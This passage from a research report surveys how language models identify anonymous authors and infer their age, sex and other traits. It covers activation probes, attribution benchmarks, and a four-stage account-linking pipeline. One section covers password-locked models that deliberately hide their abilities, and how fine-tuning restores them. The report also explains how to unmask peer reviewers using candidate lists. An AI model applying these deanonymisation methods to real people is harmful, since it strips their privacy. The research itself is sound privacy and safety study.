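In another test, the agent received no targets and had to draw up a shortlist of 20 possible authors before ranking them. Using web search and the model's own memory, it shortlisted the real author 1.2% of the time but never identified them in its ranking. With the database, it shortlisted the real author 78.1% of the time. Its first choice was right for 7.8% of all articles, and one of its top three was right for 15.6%.

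The agent therefore relied mostly on the database to find candidates, and it was not very good at choosing between them. When the shortlist included the real author, the agent ranked that person first 12.5% of the time, whereas a random pick from 20 would be right 5% of the time. Narayanan and colleagues got 20% in 2012 with 100,000 bloggers and about 1,200 measurements per post. News articles are probably harder than blogs because editors smooth out the style, but a handful of averages also leaves out most of what older stylometric methods measure. The agent does take less effort, since it needs no specially trained classifier.

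### Reading attributes from activations

With a downloadable model, a user can skip the written answer and look for the attribute in the model's activations. A logistic probe does this with a weighted sum:

$$p=\sigma(\theta\cdot x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}$$

Here *x* is the list of activations at one point in the model, θ is the list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and *p* is the estimated probability that the user is, say, a woman. If the weighted sum of the activations is 0, *p* is 50%, and if it is 2, *p* is 88%. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

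Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained such probes on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which has 5,120 activations at each layer. They wanted to show chatbot users what the model had inferred about them. Few real conversations are labelled with the user's age or income, so the researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status, and kept a fifth for testing.

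The best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. The researchers then invited 19 people to talk to the chatbot. After six turns, the probes were right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. Over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%).

The 78% is less impressive than it sounds because the participants were so similar. All 19 had a university degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Since the probes put everyone from 18 to 64 in one group, always answering "adult, university-educated, female" would have averaged about 86%, assuming neither of the two oldest participants was over 64.

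### What a successful probe shows

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained a plain classifier on short runs of characters and words from the same invented conversations, without access to Llama's activations. It was right 92–98% of the time, so the probes, at 94–98%, did no better than a simple text classifier.

Garg suggests comparing a probe's score with what simple features of the text can achieve (the floor) and with the best score that the full text allows (the ceiling):

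$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

A probe with 96% accuracy looks excellent if the floor is 50% and the ceiling is 100%, because *U* is then 0.92. If the floor is 95%, *U* is only 0.2, and a small error in the floor could reduce it to zero. The language models had written the conversations to reveal the attributes, which left a probe hardly any room to show that Llama had worked out something less obvious. The test therefore can't establish whether Llama has such knowledge of its users.

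Probes that detect whether a statement is true have passed a harder test. Published probes trained on statements comparing the sizes of numbers reached 97% on Spanish–English translations, while Garg's text classifier did no better than chance on the same transfer. A similar test for author attributes would train probes on one group of people and topics and test them on another where the obvious words no longer help.

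Even a probe that beats the text classifier shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. The activations contain a lot about the text the model has just read, and the probe learns from labels which parts to combine. For example, a probe could identify a British writer from how the activations represent the word "daft" in the ferry comment, even if the model would have given an American the same reply.

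To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Chen and colleagues did this by pushing the activations along a probe's direction:

$$x' = x + N\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction and *N* is the strength of the push. They asked 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each with opposite pushes. GPT-4 then had to match each answer to a kind of user. It got 28 of 30 right for gender, 29 for socioeconomic status, and all 30 for age and education. In one case, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status it answered that there were no direct flights.

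So these directions can affect what the model writes, but a large artificial change to the activations may have effects that the model's ordinary activations don't. The probes that read attributes most accurately were not the best at steering. A second set, trained on activations at the end of the user's own message, steered the model better.

It matters whether the model uses the information if we want to know whether the labels brought out an existing ability or taught a new one, though not if we only want to know a stranger's age. If a simple text classifier does just as well with the same labels, the probe's success is weak evidence that the model already had the ability.

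### Probes on real conversations

The invented conversations also made the task much too easy. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two small models using about 34,500 real chatbot conversations from users who had reported their own details. They kept each person's conversations in the same data split, so a probe couldn't score well by recognising someone from the training data.

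The probes usually beat guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. The best F1 scores were around 40 out of 100 when all the categories of an attribute were included, and around 70 when there were only two equally common categories. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, directly, with its reasoning mode switched off. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of seven attributes, gender (59 against 50) and English proficiency (70 against 59). On education it scored 33 against 60. Each guess relied on a single conversation, which may have contained little evidence about the writer.

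In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, researchers removed users' explicit statements about themselves from their chat histories and gave the rest to an open model, which scored an F1 of 0.76 for gender, 0.51 for age and 0.86 for country. XGBoost, a standard classifier that learns from labels, scored 0.64, 0.48 and 0.52. The language model's general knowledge helped more here than the classifier's labelled examples, especially for country. Longer histories revealed more. On average, the language model's guess about gender settled on the right answer after a quarter of a person's messages, and its guess about age did so after just over half.

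### A proposal to measure author recognition

Training a separate probe for each attribute finds only the attributes somebody thought to label. The writer Gwern proposed a broader approach in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* (2025), reasoning that a prompt can show that a model has certain information but not that it lacks it. Nobody has reported results from this approach yet.

The proposal uses sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a model's tangled activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as San Francisco or a writer in their twenties. A researcher would collect one person's writing on many topics and keep the features that stay the same throughout. Gwern calls the result a "persona".

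The researcher could then force the wrong persona on the model and measure how much worse it predicts the author's writing. The increase in loss, in bits per character, would indicate how much the model normally gains from recognising the author. Telling the model the author's age or sex should partly reduce this loss, and the size of the reduction would show how much of the recognition those facts explain. If the ages are known, the researcher could also plot how accuracy rises with the amount of text.

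Features that stay constant across someone's posts may reflect a favourite subject as well as a style, so topic could again be mistaken for style. Sparse autoencoders are also not always the best tool for finding what a model knows. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to hold secrets, in one case the user's gender, and found that sparse autoencoders helped to uncover them, but less than methods that used only the model's written output.

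### Restoring hidden abilities by fine-tuning

The best evidence on how few examples fine-tuning needs to elicit an ability comes from models whose abilities researchers hid on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these models on good answers, without the password, and measured how much of the lost performance returned.

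On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. The researchers suggest this is because a long answer contains more information and is harder to memorise. A worked solution shows the model how to approach the whole task, while the letter of the correct answer to a four-option question gives it at most two bits of information.

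Guessing an author's sex is much more like a multiple-choice question, since each label conveys at most one bit. Bringing out a hidden ability of this kind would probably take hundreds of labelled writers. One example can be enough when the model only has to learn which of a few rules the questioner wants, as in the toy case from Donoway and colleagues, but the question "Is the author a man or a woman?" already specifies the rule.

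The quality of the answers in the demonstrations also mattered. When a weaker model wrote the demonstrations, the locked models outperformed it but did not reach their full ability, however many they saw. Author labels guessed by a person or another model might limit author inference in the same way.

More worryingly, training on demonstrations from one school subject also restored performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. If author inference works the same way, training a model on harmless labels, such as whether a writer is British or American, might also make it better at guessing more sensitive attributes, though none of the experiments tested this.

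There are good reasons to doubt that so few examples would be enough in other cases. The training that locked the models also trained them to do the task well when the password was present, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to elicit. Small models that had been locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may need far more examples when the right behaviour is less salient.

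A plain question may already elicit most of a model's ability to infer an author's sex. In the blog test by Shrivastava and colleagues, adding many correctly labelled examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only about three points. Age leaves more room for improvement. On RedDust, a fine-tuned RoBERTa did much better than GPT-4o, a far larger model, but we don't know from this whether closing the gap would take ten labels or ten thousand.

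No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported how accuracy changes with the number of labels for a private attribute such as age, sex, income or health. The closest result is Zhang and Zhang's table, which counts articles per author and concerns recognising particular people. A useful experiment would fine-tune one model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled writers, test it on new people and new topics, and train a simple text classifier on the same labels for comparison. If the language model improved sharply after ten labels and the classifier didn't, that would be good evidence of a latent ability.

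A few labelled examples let a user measure how accurate the model's guesses are, even if they don't improve accuracy. With 100 labelled writers similar to the targets, the user can measure an accuracy of 80% to within about eight percentage points, and start to see whether the model's confident guesses are right more often than the others.

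## Naming the author of a single text

In 2023 a user of LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers post, gave GPT-4's base model a comment from the site followed by the start of a byline, and checked which names the model predicted next. It assigned about 92% probability to the right person, who had written more than 11,000 comments there. For a comment by someone else in the same discussion, it assigned about 6% to the right first name, which ranked fourth.

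The model gave the other person's first name a probability of 6% after reading their own comment, but only 0.005% after reading the prolific commenter's. Their own comment thus made their name about 1,100 times as likely. Both comments replied to the same post, so the general topic can't explain the difference, although the two people made different points about it. A weaker base model with the same training cutoff gave the prolific commenter just over 1%.

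### Why a text predictor learns to recognise authors

Truesight of this kind is a natural result of training a model to predict text, because different people would finish the same sentence differently. An ideal predictor would average over everyone who might be the author:

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_{a}p(a\mid x_{<t})\;p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $x_t$ is the next word, and *a* is a possible author. The first factor is the probability that *a* is writing, and the second is how likely *a* is to use that word.

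The last word of the ferry comment comes after "Nobody at the council will own it, which is". Suppose the island doctor would write "daft" here 20% of the time and other plausible authors 1% of the time. A model with no information about the doctor gives "daft" a probability of 1%, so its loss is 6.6 bits when the word appears. A model that gives the doctor a 50% probability of being the author gives "daft" 10.5%, and its loss is 3.3 bits. The word is also evidence about the author, and it should raise the second model's probability for the doctor to about 95%.

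Mosteller and Wallace did the same kind of updating with "upon" and a few dozen other words to choose between two candidates. A language model can in principle do it with every word, for anyone whose writing it has seen enough of. It also gets direct practice at naming authors from web pages, because articles and forum posts usually come with a name, which the model has to predict like the rest of the text.

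Training a model to be an assistant doesn't reward inferring who wrote a text, and early testers thought it had weakened the skill. Gwern, the prolific commenter, found that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4 responded to his comment by listing famous machine-learning researchers, most of whom write nothing like him. He thought the assistants still had a lot of truesight but that their guesses had narrowed to a few famous names.

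Other people's results show that the assistants could still identify at least one author, Gwern, though whether they did depended on the prompt. Claude firmly identified him as the author of his comment, and one person got ChatGPT to name him by wording the request more like a document to complete. In another informal test, the public chat version of GPT-4 named him ten times out of ten.

### Writers who tried it on themselves

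By April 2026, a chatbot could identify some writers when asked directly who wrote a text. Piper (2026) reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series. It also recognised her in a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. She had turned off the chatbot's memory, and she got the same result through the API, the interface that programmers use, as did a friend on his own computer.

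In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, the blogger jefftk (2026) gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google three short unpublished passages about his family and a dance he helps to organise. All the models named him each time. None of them identified him when given four college application drafts from 2003, and he suspects that his style has changed more than Piper's.

Stevens (2026), who has published a great deal online, describes himself in *Claude knows who you are* as a very minor internet personality. He says that Claude reliably identifies his writing while claiming not to know who he is. We can't use reports like this to estimate how often models succeed, because people are more likely to write about a chatbot that identified them than about one that didn't.

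### A test on 18,677 texts

Desai and colleagues measured the success rate on six collections of texts. Each model received one text and a fixed prompt that asked for the author's full name, or the username for a Reddit comment, along with the model's reasons and its confidence. For papers, the team scored an answer as correct if it named any of the paper's authors.

Two of the collections were private, so no model can have seen them in training with the authors' names attached. The larger one has 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote in 2020 for ICML, a machine-learning conference. One of the researchers, a former program co-chair of the conference, ran all the tests on these reviews himself so that his colleagues never saw them. His university's ethics board approved this. The smaller collection has 398 reviews that six people, including four of the researchers, contributed from their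 own files.

The other four collections were public, but everything in them appeared after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, so Opus could not have memorised the texts. This is slightly less certain for Claude Fable 5.2. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but it came out in November, and developers sometimes use newer text in the later stages of training.

The researchers also removed bylines, acknowledgements and bibliographies, and left out Reddit comments that contained the username or linked to a personal page. They queried the models through APIs after a coding tool, in an early run, quoted its account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written.

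| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Reviews from six people | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Language-processing papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
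| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

The models scored lowest on the journal reviews, partly because a detector called Pangram labelled about half of them as AI-written, and the models could rarely name a human author for those. On the rest, Fable 5.2 was right 39% of the time. On reviews for journals in the *Nature* family, whose reviewers tend to be prominent, it was right 78% of the time.

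DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the test with downloadable weights, did very badly on everything. It may not represent the best open models, though. In the same paper, Kimi K3.1 Pro was clearly better than DeepSeek at recognising AI-written text, but the researchers didn't ask it to name people.

The ability is also improving quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after Opus 5.5, and it correctly named almost twice as many Reddit users from their comments. Running these tests is cheap. Desai and colleagues estimate that all their human-author experiments cost about $2,700, or about three cents for each of nearly 100,000 answers. The estimate leaves out some runs.

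Models would probably do worse on most anonymous writing than they did on conference reviews. Anyone reading an ICML review can tell that a machine-learning researcher wrote it, and models have been trained on papers by these researchers. Singling out one of 3,342 reviewers takes about 12 bits of information, compared with 17 for the 100,000 bloggers in the 2012 study by Narayanan and colleagues. ICML also posts a list of its reviewers online, which may have been in the models' training data, although the list doesn't show who wrote which review.

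Giving Fable 5.2 that list of 3,672 names and telling it to choose one raised its accuracy from 55% to 76% on a sample of 2,000 ICML reviews. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. When the real reviewer was on the list, the model picked that person about 90% of the time. An author with a grudge about a rejected paper could download the same list.

### What makes an author recognisable

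The most important factor seems to be how much of the person's writing the model saw in training. For Reddit, the researchers counted how often each user had posted in the same subreddit (a forum within Reddit) over the year to May 2026:

| Posts and comments in that subreddit | Comments tested | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
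| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Fiction shows the same pattern. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of stories by people with no profile on the book site Goodreads, 50% of stories by authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there, and all 34 stories by authors with more than 10,000.

Accuracy also depends on the subject. Fable 5.2 named the users behind 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions. The researchers suggest that AI companies may have trained their models on more text from programming forums to make them better at coding.

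When a model rates its familiarity with a name from 0 to 3, that rating predicts success better than outside measures such as posting activity and citation counts. For Opus 5.5 on Reddit, the rating separated the accounts the model could identify from the rest with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for posting activity. On ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those it rated 3. The number of times a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public text collection was much less informative, with a correlation of 0.31, and paper and citation counts were worse still.

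A model can still identify people it gave a low rating. Gemini 4 Argon correctly named the user behind 126 Reddit comments, and it had rated 70 of those users below 1.5. It was right about only 6% of the accounts it rated that low, but there were far more of them than accounts with higher ratings. This fits Stevens's observation that a model can recall nothing about someone when given only their name, yet produce that name when given the right text.

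Longer reasoning helps mainly with accounts that are only slightly familiar to the model. Raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its accuracy on these accounts from 8% to 38%. Accuracy on very familiar accounts started at 88% and barely changed, while accuracy on unfamiliar ones rose from zero to 8%. The slightly familiar group contained only about 19 accounts, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most on such accounts. Desai and colleagues compare this with factual questions, where reasoning helps models recall obscure facts more than famous ones.

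Assistants now answer when asked plainly who wrote a text, so an attacker no longer needs clever prompts or labelled examples. Success depends mostly on what the model learned about the person, and extra reasoning brings out some of the knowledge that a quick answer misses.

Text length and self-citation also make a difference. Fable 5.2 identified 14% of stories shorter than 500 words and 43% of those longer than 4,000. The Reddit comments all had at least 200 words, much more than a typical forum reply, so accuracy on typical replies would presumably be lower. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited their own work, compared with 17% of the others. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, and they account for only about a quarter of its correct answers.

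### How much of it is style

A model could name a paper's author just by knowing who works on the subject. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers that Pangram labelled as human-written. Opus 5.5 had to name two researchers, one junior and one senior, and the team counted the answer as correct if either was an author of the paper.

The model succeeded for 12% of the papers when given five keywords and asked who works on the problem. It succeeded for 53% when given the title and abstract, and for 76% when given the full text and asked who wrote it.

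Several things besides style could explain the last step, from 53% to 76%. An abstract already has a style, and while the full text adds more sentences to judge it by, it also adds the choice of datasets and methods, and citations of the authors' earlier papers. The wording of the question changed as well, and with 34 papers the gap amounts to eight of them. The test does show that a broad topic is rarely enough to identify the author, while a specific research idea often is.

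In a similar test on journal reviews, Opus 5.5 named 2% of reviewers when it saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% when it saw the review. So the model isn't simply naming the most obvious expert to review the paper. But it may still be relying on content, since a review contains its author's opinions and technical preferences.

The best hint that style can be enough to identify an author is that Piper's samples included film reviews and reports on schoolwork, kinds of writing she had never published. Another hint is that AI rewriting meant to disguise an author's style lowered accuracy in nearly all the collections, even though it kept the content.

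The models' explanations don't settle the question. Piper considered many of them nonsense. Claude, for example, justified naming her by claiming that effective altruists (members of a movement she has written about) famously love the film she had reviewed. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon, with access to Google, check a set of explanations. It judged 96% of the checkable claims true, but it had written some of the explanations itself. Even a true claim may not be what led the model to its answer.

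Explanations for correct answers more often mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research, while those for wrong answers more often mentioned the layout of the review. If a model's explanation mentions only the format, the model probably hasn't recognised the author.

### When a model's confidence can be trusted

A person who wants to unmask somebody needs to know which answers to believe. The table covers the four public collections together.

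| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Answers with confidence of 25% or more | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17% | 27% | 25% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15% | 17% | 18% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22% | 15% | 27% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14% | 11% | 16% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% | 72% | 7% |

Fable 5.2's stated confidence is too low. Answers it gave with a confidence of 25% or above were right 87% of the time. These made up a quarter of all its answers, so keeping only them gives a precision of 87% and a recall of about 22%. The 2012 blog program reached just over 80% precision at about 10% recall, and it had samples of every candidate's writing to compare, while Fable 5.2 had none. The comparison is only rough because the two tests used very different texts.

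The Claude models rarely made confident mistakes. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, and Opus 5.5 did so in 0.4%. The figure was 3.3% for Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek, whose confidence is almost useless for judging whether its answers are right.

Another way to check a model's answer, without knowing the correct one, is to ask several times. The researchers ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments. It gave the same username every time for 404 of them, and 310 of those answers (77%) were right. Repetition exposed far fewer mistakes in Lee's test with the three students, where models kept making the same stereotyped guess. Those models had only three people to choose from, while a model guessing a username has thousands of options, so its wrong guesses can vary more.

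### Imitating the people it recognises

A model that has learned how someone writes might be able to imitate their writing as well as recognise it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the subreddit where each was active, but no writing samples, and had it write two comments in the style of each account. They then showed it the imitations one at a time and asked who wrote them.

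| Accounts | Number | Opus 5.5 attributed an imitation to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Rated familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Rated familiar, but not identified | 219 | 4% |
| Identified, but not rated familiar | 31 | 16% |
| Neither | 149 | 0% |

The model evidently stores information about these users that it can retrieve from their names alone, and this overlaps with what it uses to recognise them. In the second row, information about an account was hardly any use unless the model could also recognise the account's comments.

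It is unknown whether the imitations would fool anyone else. The same model wrote and judged them, so it could have matched a user to its own caricature, built from one or two favourite subjects, that the user's friends would recognise as fake.

### Two tests of blind review

Many conferences and journals use double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors don't know each other's names. The ICML results concern identifying reviewers. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) studied identifying authors, using much weaker models and a much easier task. The model saw a paper's title and abstract and five names, one of them a real author, and had to rank the names.

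When the real author was listed with four wrong names from the same field, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B ranked the real author first 42% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3 70B did so 40% of the time. Qwen scored 69% when the wrong names could come from any field, so much of that higher score came from matching people to subjects. Llama's score fell to 37% when the wrong names came from a stricter search for researchers on the same topic.

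Twenty graduate researchers tried the same task and were right 11% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from picking names at random. They judged 100 papers in total, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. They may have tended to pick names they had heard of. Gloire and Mitra present the model's 42% as nearly a fourfold improvement over the researchers, but chance is the better baseline, and the models did about twice as well as chance.

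The papers date from 2024 and 2025. Gloire and Mitra removed those with earlier preprints and relied on the models' documented cutoffs in 2023. But Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, so relying on the cutoffs protects less against memorised papers than using only texts from after a model's release.

They also found that seniority made almost no difference, which seems to contradict the results on familiarity. The model's shortlist of about two names included a paper's most published author 54% of the time and its least published author 52% of the time. In the private reviews that Desai and colleagues collected, by contrast, Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior people and 23% of those by the other four.

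The candidate list probably explains most of this. A model given a junior researcher's name only has to judge whether it fits the topic better than four others. Without a list, the model has to produce the name itself, which it can't do for someone it has learned little about. Gloire and Mitra first tried letting their models name authors freely, but abandoned that approach because the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. Fable 5.2 named an author of 46% of recent papers without a list.

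Paper authors were never very well hidden, though. Desai and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Hill and Provost that identified authors 40–45% of the time from citations alone. Reviews usually contain few citations, so the threat to reviewers' anonymity is newer.

### Who can be named so far

The percentages for texts overstate the risk to a typical person, because active users are easier to recognise and also contributed more texts. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 Reddit users at least once, 29% of the story writers and 22% of the journal reviewers. Those samples also favour people who write at length. For Reddit, the researchers picked subreddits where they expected long comments.

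The people most exposed are those who have published a lot under one name or username and now write something unsigned on a related subject. They include established authors, active researchers and heavy users of specialist forums. Deleting their old posts won't protect them, because the models have already learned from those posts.

People with little public writing are much harder to name. Desai and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Adewumi and colleagues and one by Hicke and Mimno, in which models recognised famous authors but struggled with less popular ones. Piper gave Claude passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and it identified none of them. It sometimes named other members of their social circle, including Piper herself, so a better-known friend may be wrongly named as the author.

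Having few posts in a forum now protects Reddit users less than it did. For users with 1 to 50 posts, accuracy rose from 7% with Opus 5.5 to 13% with Fable 5.2. AI-written texts are still hard to trace to a person. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of the journal reviews that Pangram labelled as AI-written.

For most Reddit users, the name the model gives is a pseudonym. That can be enough to expose someone who posts a confession from a throwaway account and is well known on the same forum under another username. To learn who they are offline, an attacker would still have to connect that username to a real person.

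## Linking accounts and searching for the person behind them

Someone trying to identify the person behind an account can start with the facts its posts reveal. Each fact rules some people out, and a few ordinary facts together may leave only one person.

Suppose the doctor who wrote the ferry comment has posted enough for a reader to work out five facts about him. The starting figure below is roughly the population of the United Kingdom, and the share of people who fit each fact is invented. A fact that fits one person in 2ᵏ provides *k* bits of information.

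| What the posts reveal | Share of people it fits | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Everyone | 0 | 67,000,000 |
| Lives on a small island | 1 in 512 | 9 | 131,000 |
| Is a doctor | 1 in 256 | 8 | 512 |
| Is a man | 1 in 2 | 1 | 256 |
| Is in his fifties | 1 in 8 | 3 | 32 |
| Grows roses | 1 in 8 | 3 | 4 |

Singling out one person in 67 million takes 26 bits of information, and these facts provide 24. One more fact that is true of a quarter of people would probably be enough.

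The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, which they often aren't. Learning that a doctor has a high income adds very little, because most doctors have one. The calculation also assumes that every fact is right. In the test by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4's first guesses about Reddit users matched the labels 85.5% of the time. If its errors were independent, five guesses would all be right only 46% of the time, so a searcher who ruled out every candidate with a mismatch would usually rule out the real author. It works better to score each candidate's overall fit and allow a mismatch or two.

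### Records that are already in tables

The classic results on combining facts come from structured data, where each fact has its own column. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, estimates that an American's zip code, sex and birth date together provide about 29.7 bits of information, while singling out one person in the US takes between 28 and 29. The 29.7 figure is approximate because some zip codes have far more residents than others. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from 1990 census data that the combination of these three facts was probably unique for 87% of Americans. The share fell to 53% when she used the town instead of the zip code, and to 18% when she used the county.

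Sweeney also showed how to get from the facts to a name. She bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It listed the name, address, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Hospital records that states shared without names often contained the other details.

The well-known 87% figure may be too high. Golle repeated the analysis with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%. Few people post their full date of birth on a forum, so someone working from posts needs other facts to identify them.

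Tastes can do the job. In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of about 480,000 subscribers, without names, for a programming contest. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much someone would have to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. They scored each record *r* roughly as follows:

$$\text{score}(r)=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\log n_i}\,s_i(r)$$

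Here $n_i$ is the number of subscribers who rated film *i*, and $s_i(r)$ measures how closely the rating and date in the record match what the searcher knows. Obscure films count for more because fewer people have rated them. The program returned a match only if the best score exceeded the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the Netflix records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. However, the researchers took these ratings and dates from the Netflix records themselves. When they instead used public ratings from a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, they found convincing matches for two of them.

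Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave the Netflix task to AI agents, which are language models that can run code or use tools such as a web browser. The agents had plain-language instructions and a pool of 1,000 subscribers. With eight noisy ratings, GPT-5 found 99.0% of targets and the older method found 98.8%. With two ratings, GPT-5 found 79.2% and Claude 4.5 found 53.3%. Ko and colleagues compare GPT-5's result with 56.0% for the older method, but that version allowed dates to be off by 14 days when the researchers had shifted them by up to 21. A version that allowed 21 days found 60.2%. So the older method still works very well on tidy data, and the agent's main advantage is that nobody has to program it.

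Ko and colleagues also tested an agent on much less tidy data, 40 search histories from logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006. The agent found 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate. The researchers had chosen histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so a quarter isn't a typical success rate.

### Linking accounts from ordinary posts

Forum posts have no columns at all. Lermen and colleagues built a system that handles them in four stages:

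1. **Extract.** A language model reads an account's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as the person's job, city and hobbies.
2. **Search.** Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program then shortlists the candidates whose numbers are closest to the target's.
3. **Reason.** A model compares the shortlisted candidates with the target and picks the likeliest match.
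4. **Calibrate.** The program estimates how trustworthy each match is and discards the doubtful ones.

In one test, researchers started from the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people and looked for their accounts among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. These people had linked to LinkedIn from their Hacker News profiles, so the researchers knew the right answers. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test.

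Another test used the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users. Each history was split in two, with a year of comments removed from the middle, and the task was to match the earlier half to the later half in a pool of 10,000. The table gives recall at two levels of precision.

| Method | Hacker News, 90% precision | Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit halves, 90% precision | Reddit halves, 99% precision |
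|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With reasoning and ranking | not used | not used | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The 45.1% figure is less certain than it looks. Lermen and colleagues give 33.0% elsewhere in the paper for what appears to be the same test at the same precision, and don't explain the difference. At 99% precision, 445 correct matches allow only about four wrong ones, so one or two extra mistakes can change the result a lot, while the figures at 90% precision are more stable.

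The older method also used much less information. For Hacker News it used 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether someone knew a particular programming language, and for the Reddit halves it used only the list of forums where a person had commented. Its near-zero scores show that it doesn't suit this kind of data, but a stylometric program, which the researchers didn't try, might have done better.

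A third test compared the methods more fairly by giving both the same film titles, ratings and dates, which a language model had extracted from Reddit posts. The task was to match 9,781 people's posts in the largest film forum to their posts in five smaller ones. The new system matched 8.5% of them at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, where the older method matched none. At 90% precision, the new system matched 3.1% of people who had discussed only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more in both.

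### What each stage adds

The other steps depend on extraction, but extraction isn't enough by itself. The older method also used attributes a language model had extracted from the Hacker News posts, and it still found almost nobody.

The search stage often puts the right candidate on the shortlist but is less reliable at ranking them first. For the Reddit halves, the right candidate was among the closest 15 about 80% of the time and was the closest about 60% of the time. The reasoning stage then identifies some of the people who were shortlisted but not ranked first. It can't identify the other roughly 20%, because they never reach the shortlist.

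Calibration matters most to someone who must avoid mistakes. For the Reddit halves, the program ranked its proposed matches by having a model compare them two at a time. This nearly doubled recall at 99% precision. A stalker with one target couldn't use this method, because it needs a large batch of matches to compare. It also made results worse in the film test, where a weaker model did the ranking and a stronger one had already stated its confidence in each match.

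### Searching the open web

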